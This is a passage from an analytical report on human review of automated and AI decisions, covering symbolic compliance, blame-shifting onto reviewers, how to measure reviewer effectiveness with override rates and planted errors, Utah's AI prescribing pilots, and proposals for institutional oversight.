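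In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS calls it a mistake to assume that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system. It recommends presuming that a decision is automated when reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations. The organisation would then have to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and provide effective oversight. This would remove the incentive for token review, but the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation can't be fined for ignoring its advice.

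One of the paper's examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, in northern England, used from 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but often followed its estimates. The EDPS treats this as automation bias, although frequent agreement alone doesn't prove bias.

A better example shows that the people overseeing a system may lack real authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. The advisers weren't reviewing individual students' grades, but the regulator could still point to outside experts whose advice it was free to ignore.

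The same paper disputes the belief that people and machines work well together because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. People may slow the machine down and make its decisions less consistent, while the machine's speed leaves them too little time to think. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give this warning some support, at least where the AI is better than the people. Lawmakers who require a human in every decision have in effect assumed that people and machines do make up for each other's weaknesses.

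### Green's survey of 41 policies

These assumptions are common in public-sector rules. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* covers 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for particular risk assessments, and sorts them by the human role they prescribe. Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Other documents stress that officials should keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human input.

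The law often permits a use of AI only if a human is involved. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

Green's first finding is that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. The policies seldom cite evidence that they can, and when policymakers do discuss research on how people use algorithms, they usually mention its warnings about over-reliance. Green finds this striking because governments often promote algorithms as "evidence-based". The experiments in which people left AI errors uncorrected or added their own mostly support him. But reliability varies a good deal with the job, and newer evidence such as the Colorado trial suggests that some reviewers do help.

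The second finding follows from the first. If reviewers don't provide the protection that a policy promises, the policy makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, and officials have less reason to ask whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. This is an argument about how officials and the public will respond, and it doesn't rest on a count of bad systems adopted because of an oversight rule. Later experiments by Chen and colleagues make it more plausible, because barely any scrutiny was enough to close the fairness gap. Green proposes making institutions justify their algorithms instead of relying on individual reviewers.

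Most of the rules in the table are newer than Green's survey and define human involvement more carefully than a ban on "solely" automated decisions does. This resolves part of his criticism, because an organisation can no longer comply just by involving an untrained clerk. His complaint about evidence still applies, since an organisation can comply without ever counting errors.

### Form without function

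Sociologists studied hollow compliance long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school or hospital that looks properly run attracts money and avoids criticism. If the structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid inspecting results closely, because doing so could reveal that the structure achieves nothing.

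This would explain why a bank might have a review team, a manual and a monthly report on how many files the team handled, but no figure for how many mistakes it caught. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The reviewers believe they are a safeguard, their managers assume they are checking, and the regulator sees that a review team exists.

Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). She used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to civil rights legislation. The laws banned discrimination but were unclear about what employers had to do, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination offices and written policies. These symbols could satisfy outsiders while leaving managers free to hire and promote much as before. By choosing how to comply, employers also helped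 determine what the law meant in practice.

"Meaningful human involvement" leaves organisations similar room for interpretation. An employer unsure what the ICO will accept can appoint a reviewer, write a procedure and keep a training record, all of which are easier to show to an inspector than a reviewer's judgement. Edelman studied discrimination law, so the research can't be used to estimate how many AI reviewers are only symbolic. It suggests, though, that vague duties and weak enforcement make symbolic review more likely, and the ICO has found signs of uncertainty and uneven practice.

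However, a useless reviewer is not always there to impress outsiders. Saving money could by itself explain Cigna's process. An organisation may sincerely plan for review and then cut the time for each case when its budget shrinks.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't correct errors may still be useful to an organisation that wants someone to blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person instead absorbs blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

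Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. They received much of the blame, although the light had misled them.

In a more recent case, the person blamed was partly at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Yet Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the company had left one person to watch a car that usually drove itself.

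Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* describes how people who formally approve automated decisions can be held liable for decisions they don't control. An organisation can tell regulators that a human decides, which takes the decision outside the rules for automated ones, and can tell an angry customer that the human made a mistake. A loan officer with ten seconds per file can't easily dispute either statement. Giving the officer more formal authority without more time makes this worse, because the bank can then say that the officer was free to grant the loan.

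The European rules don't shift liability to the reviewer. The GDPR places duties on the organisation that controls the data, and the AI Act places them on the companies that build and use the system. A fine like Uber's therefore goes to the company. But the rules don't prevent a bank from disciplining the officer or the public from blaming the officer.

### Can courts demand more than presence?

A duty to have a reviewer can be worth enacting even if many organisations at first comply only for show. Once the law requires a reviewer, a claimant's lawyer and the court have reason to ask who that person was, what they read and whether they could have decided otherwise. Edelman also noticed that offices set up as symbols can end up with staff who believe in the offices' purpose and push for real change.

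Judges have begun to ask such questions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role was much more than symbolic. The federal judge in the Cigna case likewise wanted more than a doctor pressing a button, although he was interpreting a promise in the patients' insurance plans rather than a law about AI.

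Edelman's later research shows that courts can also come to accept symbolic compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues analysed 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to treat the existence of anti-discrimination structures as evidence that an employer had complied, without asking whether the structures worked. They deferred most when the claimant had little power and when the case depended on something they couldn't observe directly.

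Refused applicants and suspended drivers usually have little power, and nobody can directly observe whether a reviewer thought about a case. But software often records how long a file was open, which documents the reviewer opened and how often the reviewer disagreed. With these records, a court can test a claim of human review more easily than courts in the 1970s could test an employer's good intentions. Cigna's own records, for example, revealed that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

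Getting those records takes time and persistence. The Uber investigation needed 171 complainants, and the fine came four years after the last conduct it covered. If reassurance also discourages complaints, the sham oversight that reassures people most may take the longest to reach a judge.

Courts may also push organisations towards the wrong remedy. A bank that loses a case over token review could respond by giving its officers more time and telling them to disagree with the system more often. Their involvement would look more genuine, but if they are like most of the bail judges, the change would also lead to more wrong decisions.

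## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight corrects errors?

The override rate, the share of all cases in which reviewers override the AI system, is easy to monitor. It will rise if a bank tells its officers to disagree with the system more often. But two reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects. Suppose each reviews 10,000 loan decisions, 300 of which the system got wrong.

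| | Skilled reviewer | Unskilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions fixed | 150 | 10 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 50 | 190 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 50% | 3.3% |
| False-override rate | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistakes remaining | 200 | 480 |

The skilled reviewer removes a third of the system's mistakes, while the unskilled reviewer adds 180 mistakes. Someone who overrode 200 decisions at random would fix about six mistakes, and the unskilled reviewer does little better.

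A very low override rate can show that review is failing, though no override rate can show that it works. If the bank knows that its system makes about 300 mistakes and the reviewers override only ten decisions, they can have corrected at most ten of those mistakes.

### Deciding some cases again

To find out whether review reduces errors, the bank can have experts redecide the 200 cases in which reviewers overrode the system. It doesn't have to recheck all 10,000, because review changes only the decisions that are overridden. The experts shouldn't know what the system or the reviewer decided, because either answer could influence theirs. If each case has two possible outcomes, and 150 of the overrides were right and 50 were wrong, review reduced the number of errors by 100.

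Checking overrides doesn't reveal the mistakes that reviewers missed, so the experts also need to check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers left unchanged. The skilled reviewer left 150 mistakes among 9,800 such outputs, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 15. The bank could then estimate a hit rate of 50 per cent, with a margin of error from about 38 to 63 per cent.

The experts have to be very accurate. If they were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, they would wrongly report about 20 mistakes among the 985 correct decisions in the sample, more than the 15 real ones. The bank can reduce this problem by having two experts decide each case separately and by giving them better evidence than the reviewer had, such as full bank statements.

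An organisation can also check decisions against later outcomes. When a reviewer overrides a refusal and grants a loan, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repays it. If these customers default far more often than the ones the system accepted, the overrides are probably doing harm. The bank can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them. Lending to a small random share would cost money but give direct evidence about wrongful refusals. Where the law allows it, the bank could also send a random half of its cases to reviewers, let the system decide the rest alone, and compare the results.

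### Planting errors

Real mistakes accumulate slowly when a system is nearly always right. An organisation can test reviewers sooner by mixing files with known errors into their ordinary work, as long as it makes sure no test decision takes effect. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test when it showed hotline staff wrong risk scores.

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their hit rate is probably between about 30 and 50 per cent. The margin of error, about 10 percentage points, comes from a standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100). Halving it takes four times as many planted errors. If reviewers caught eight of only 20 planted errors, the range would be roughly 20 to 60 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. The bank also couldn't conclude that a reviewer who caught 50 out of 100 was better than one who caught 40, because that gap could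 easily be due to luck.

The test also needs correct files, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by overriding everything. Suppose the same reviewers wrongly override 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, which suggests a false-override rate of between about 1.2 and 3 per cent. At the rates found in the test, reviewing the bank's 10,000 decisions would fix 90 to 150 mistakes and create about 120 to 290. Review probably creates more mistakes than it fixes, but the ranges overlap, so even a test with 1,100 files can't settle the question. Checking the actual overrides would be a better way to answer it, and the planted errors are more useful for finding out which kinds of mistake reviewers miss.

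Airports already test their security officers with planted threats. Bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that officers hardly ever see one, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The officers get regular feedback on how many they spot. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport spotted 88 per cent of the planted threats, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

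The researchers also asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 planted images. About a third either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the images of loose items in trays but 8 per cent of the images of bags. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes could score well without being good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the test serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic.

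The 88 per cent is weak evidence of how well a loan officer would do, because airport officers search the bags themselves and don't check an AI system's answer. Their false alarms also do less damage than a loan officer's false overrides, which can become the final decision. As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, an alarm leads to a second search of the bag, so a false one usually delays a passenger by a few minutes.

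A bank that copies the method should plant errors that resemble its system's real ones, such as misread irregular incomes. Because a planted file has no applicant to phone, the test would underrate an officer who finds mistakes mainly by talking to people, unless bank staff played the applicants. Reviewers who know that the bank plants errors may also be more suspicious than usual. That would make a one-off test misleading, but in a permanent programme the extra vigilance could help, provided that false overrides don't rise with it.

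### Why did the reviewer miss it?

The bank can't tell from a low hit rate what to change. It can start with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out: power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. The researchers treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and list 16 factors that can help or hinder it, from software design to exhaustion and time pressure. One factor, accountability, can do both, because having to justify an override can make reviewers either more careful or more reluctant to disagree.

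Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who has the first three of these is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a bank can't fairly blame an officer for a wrongful refusal that the officer had no power to reverse.

Gaube and colleagues go into more detail about where review can fail. They name three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it, which the bank could apply to the electrician's refusal as follows:

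| Condition | Question about the electrician's refusal | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Did the officer have her bank statements? | The documents attached to the file |
| The reviewer detects it | Did the officer see that her income was irregular? | Whether the officer opened the statements |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | Did the officer realise that the system had misread it? | The officer's reasons in test cases |
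| The reviewer is able to act | Did the officer have the authority and skill to grant the loan? | Permissions, training and private interviews |
| Intervention is feasible | Was there time to do so before the refusal went out? | How long an override takes, compared with the workload |

A bank should also test whether an override has any effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system may collect a person's answer and then not use it. The paper distinguishes setups in which the person can change the result from those in which the person can only let the system continue or stop it. For example, an officer who can only stop a refusal letter can't approve the electrician's loan.

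Correcting one wrong refusal doesn't stop the system from repeating the mistake. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time review. The first is systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. If several officers correct misread incomes, for example, they need a way to tell the developers, who can fix the cause. The second is compliance oversight, in which someone enforces the legal and contractual rules.

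Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on their framework in four settings: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people with oversight duties might each leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show that organisations using it make fewer errors.

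### Which changes to the job help?

Having reviewers **judge a case before they see the AI output** has the best experimental support. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice facts that fit it. People like the system less when they have to think about a case first, but the main drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole job in every case. That may be worthwhile for a few serious decisions, but it would remove much of the reason for automating thousands of small ones.

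Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases saves time and can prevent false overrides. One version uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. The decision takes effect automatically if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Sterz and colleagues report that this makes decisions more accurate in certain tasks.

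The benefit depends on whether the system marks the cases it gets wrong as uncertain. Suppose it marks 1,000 of the 10,000 loan decisions as uncertain, and these include 200 of its 300 mistakes. A reviewer with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-override rate of 2 per cent would fix 100 mistakes and create 16. If the same person reviewed all 10,000 decisions, they would fix 150 and create 194. But if the uncertain cases included only 50 of the mistakes, reviewing them would fix 25 and create 19, which hardly justifies the effort.

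If an employee reviewed only low-confidence loan decisions, nobody would look at the mistakes the system made confidently, and the electrician's refusal could be one of them. The bank would need to keep checking a random sample of confident decisions. It also shouldn't expect applicants to find the process fairer, since Yurrita and colleagues found no such gain from this kind of oversight.

**Protecting reviewers' time and authority** has weaker experimental support, although Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show that reviewers need some minimum amount of time. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A bank could test how much extra time helps by randomly giving some officers fewer files and comparing how well each group catches planted errors.

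Training may also help, particularly if it shows reviewers examples of the system's mistakes. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

An organisation could also **separate the reviewer who checks the decision from the official who hears the person**. The argument for this is mostly theoretical. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicts between roles, as when a hiring manager has to choose the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. An officer who spends the day calming disappointed applicants may have a similar conflict, with a motive to end the conversation rather than reopen the case. Separating the roles could also help the organisation measure how fairly applicants feel treated separately from how many errors it corrects.

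But the reviewer needs to know what the electrician says about her income. If the official who hears her doesn't pass it on, the conversation is only a courtesy, and the reviewer checks the decision without that information. The official should be able to send the case back for a new decision, and one named person should be responsible for making it. Otherwise, the bank risks the confusion that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example.

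### Utah's prescribing pilot

Organisations can also reduce review as evidence about a system accumulates. In October 2026, Utah authorised the company Nolla Health to let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

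This makes some sense, because as a system improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct decision. But 100 patients provide limited evidence, since even if none of them got a wrong prescription, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Also, once physicians check only a sample, their main job is no longer to protect the individual patient. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, they would see at least one mistake in only about 18 per cent of weeks.

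Utah's rules for another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, show a further difficulty. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and their rate of agreement with the AI has to exceed 98 per cent. They then review 1,000 cases after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and the rate has to exceed 99 per cent. After that, they check random samples each month.

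The agreement rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the AI is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and physicians never object wrongly. If they noticed every mistake, they would agree with the AI 97 per cent of the time, and the AI would probably fail. If they noticed only a fifth of the mistakes, they would agree 99.4 per cent of the time, and the AI would probably pass both stages. The state would therefore relax review sooner if physicians reviewed the AI less carefully. Utah could avoid this by having physicians write their own prescription before seeing the AI's, or by planting errors to test the physicians.

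The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, provides for outside checks. It runs for 12 months and allows Nolla to share anonymised patient data with state-vetted auditors for statistical validation. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, which makes it harder to shift the blame to the reviewing physicians. It also can't advertise in a way that implies the state's endorsement, so it has less opportunity to use the state's permission to gain trust it hasn't earned.

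In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a real loss if physicians catch mistakes in the early stages, but if they mostly click "approve", the state would learn more from carefully checking a small sample.

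### Making institutions prove that review works

A public agency in Utah at least asks for evidence while a system is in use. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes that agencies provide evidence before they adopt a system. It would replace the reliance on individual reviewers with a two-stage process that Green calls institutional oversight.

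An agency would first have to justify its plan in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was; Green's example is police facial recognition. For others, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the plan included human reviewers, the agency would have to show by experiment that they could do the job. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to test, and then testing the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

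The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The departments must also publish a report on the technology and discuss it at a public meeting.

Green's proposal would shift the debate from how a reviewer behaved to whether the agency should have bought the system. In one case Green describes, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Under the proposal, he would have had to defend the system beforehand.

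One weakness of the proposal is that it requires more evidence for algorithms than for the people they would replace. When the evidence is unclear, Green would usually let people decide alone. That protects the public from untested systems, but an agency could keep a human process that makes more mistakes because nobody has measured them. Testing the existing process in the same way would make the comparison fairer. Tests before adoption also can't reproduce a year of reviewing files that are nearly all correct, so the later monitoring may matter more.

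Johann Laux, who worked on the framework with Gaube and colleagues, proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who saw a paradox in democracy, where people can trust their institutions because elections, courts and limited powers guard against abuse.

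Laux derives six principles from this:

- **Justification:** an organisation has to give reasons for using AI and evidence that its reviewers are competent.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's motives or errors to determine the result.
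- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body controls everything, and others can check its work.
- **Accountability:** people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well its reviewers perform, in terms that ordinary people can understand.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent, but a new auditor knows less about the system. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes instead of cancelling them out. The AI Act requires two reviewers for remote biometric identification. Laux doubts that two are enough to gain much from pooling their judgement, and suggests adding a third if that is the aim. He supports Green's call for experiments but warns that they can create an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what a fair decision is.

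Neither proposal has been shown to reduce errors, but Laux's suggests a precaution for any bank that plants errors. The review team's managers shouldn't choose the planted errors or mark the results, because they would have an incentive to make the test easy.

### Would publishing poor results destroy trust?

Managers might object that applicants would stop trusting a bank that announced its reviewers miss 60 per cent of the system's mistakes, even if the bank's decisions were better than before. Some applicants might refuse to use a good system, as patients might with DocBot.

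The usual reply is that trust should depend on performance. Losing what In-Mind calls unwarranted trust can benefit people. An applicant who knows that reviewers miss most mistakes has more reason to appeal, and the bank has more reason to improve its reviewers.

This reply works only if people can tell good performance from bad, and they can't do that from a hit rate alone. Suppose the bank's reviewers have a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false-override rate of 0.5 per cent. Their review reduces the mistakes in 10,000 decisions from 300 to about 230. A rival whose staff decide everything themselves and make 1,000 mistakes in the same number of decisions has no hit rate to publish, and may look safer. The bank should therefore publish how many mistakes remain after review, how many the system would make alone and, if it knows, how many its staff made before they had the system.

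Publishing poor results may also do less damage than managers fear, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants tolerated an official who they knew did little checking. But those participants read a description, and a figure such as "misses 60 per cent of mistakes" might alarm people more. If such figures didn't alarm people, publishing them would do little to protect applicants from misplaced trust, and regulators would have to act on the figures instead.

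The case for keeping some details private is stronger. Gaube and colleagues note that attackers may target the oversight itself, and a list of the errors that reviewers most often miss would help a fraudster. A bank could publish its overall results and give the details to an independent auditor.
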